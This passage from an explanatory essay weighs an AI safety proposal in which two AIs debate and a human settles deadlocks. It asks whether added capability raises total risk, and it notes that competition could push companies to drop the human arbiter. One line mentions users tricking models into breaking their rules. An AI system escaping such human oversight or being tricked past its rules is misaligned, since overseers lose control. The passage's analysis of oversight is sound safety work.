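The proposal depends on conflict between X and Y, but that conflict can be purely verbal. Designers can let each AI read the other's work and write objections without giving it access to the other's files or controls. The course at UT Austin already sets up its code reviews this way.

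### Does more capability mean more danger?

A method that makes AIs more capable may increase the danger even if its inventors wanted safety. Suppose adversarial dialogue makes each piece of risky work 10% less likely to end in disaster, and its success leads developers to give AIs 20% more of that work. The total risk is then

1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08

times what it was, so it has risen by 8%. To break even, the method would have to make each piece of work about 17% safer.

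Weston and Foerster accept that potential harm can grow with capability, but point out that some harm comes from models that are not capable enough. For instance, a user can trick a model into breaking its rules because the model doesn't recognise the trick. They expect more capable AIs to help fix such weaknesses, if people direct the work well.

Another reply is that developers will seek the capability anyway. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reported that a team working on multi-agent systems had helped OpenAI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents on the same task. Since then, OpenAI has used many agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If developers would have given AIs 15% more risky work even without adversarial dialogue,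 the right comparison is 1.08 with 1.15, and the method reduces the risk.

This reply assumes that the timing of the capability does not matter. Christiano, who proposed the two rival teams, thinks it matters a great deal. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If that protection takes a fixed time to build, a method that brings superintelligence forward by six months leaves six months less to finish it.

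The reply also covers only the second AI. Developers have strong reasons to add one if it improves results, but competition gives them reasons to leave out the human who settles deadlocks, because the human causes most of the delay. A company could adopt the dialogue for safety, come to depend on the better answers, and then let the AIs settle their own deadlocks. Anyone who recommends the method on safety grounds therefore has to say what would keep the human in place, such as a legal requirement that also applies to competitors.
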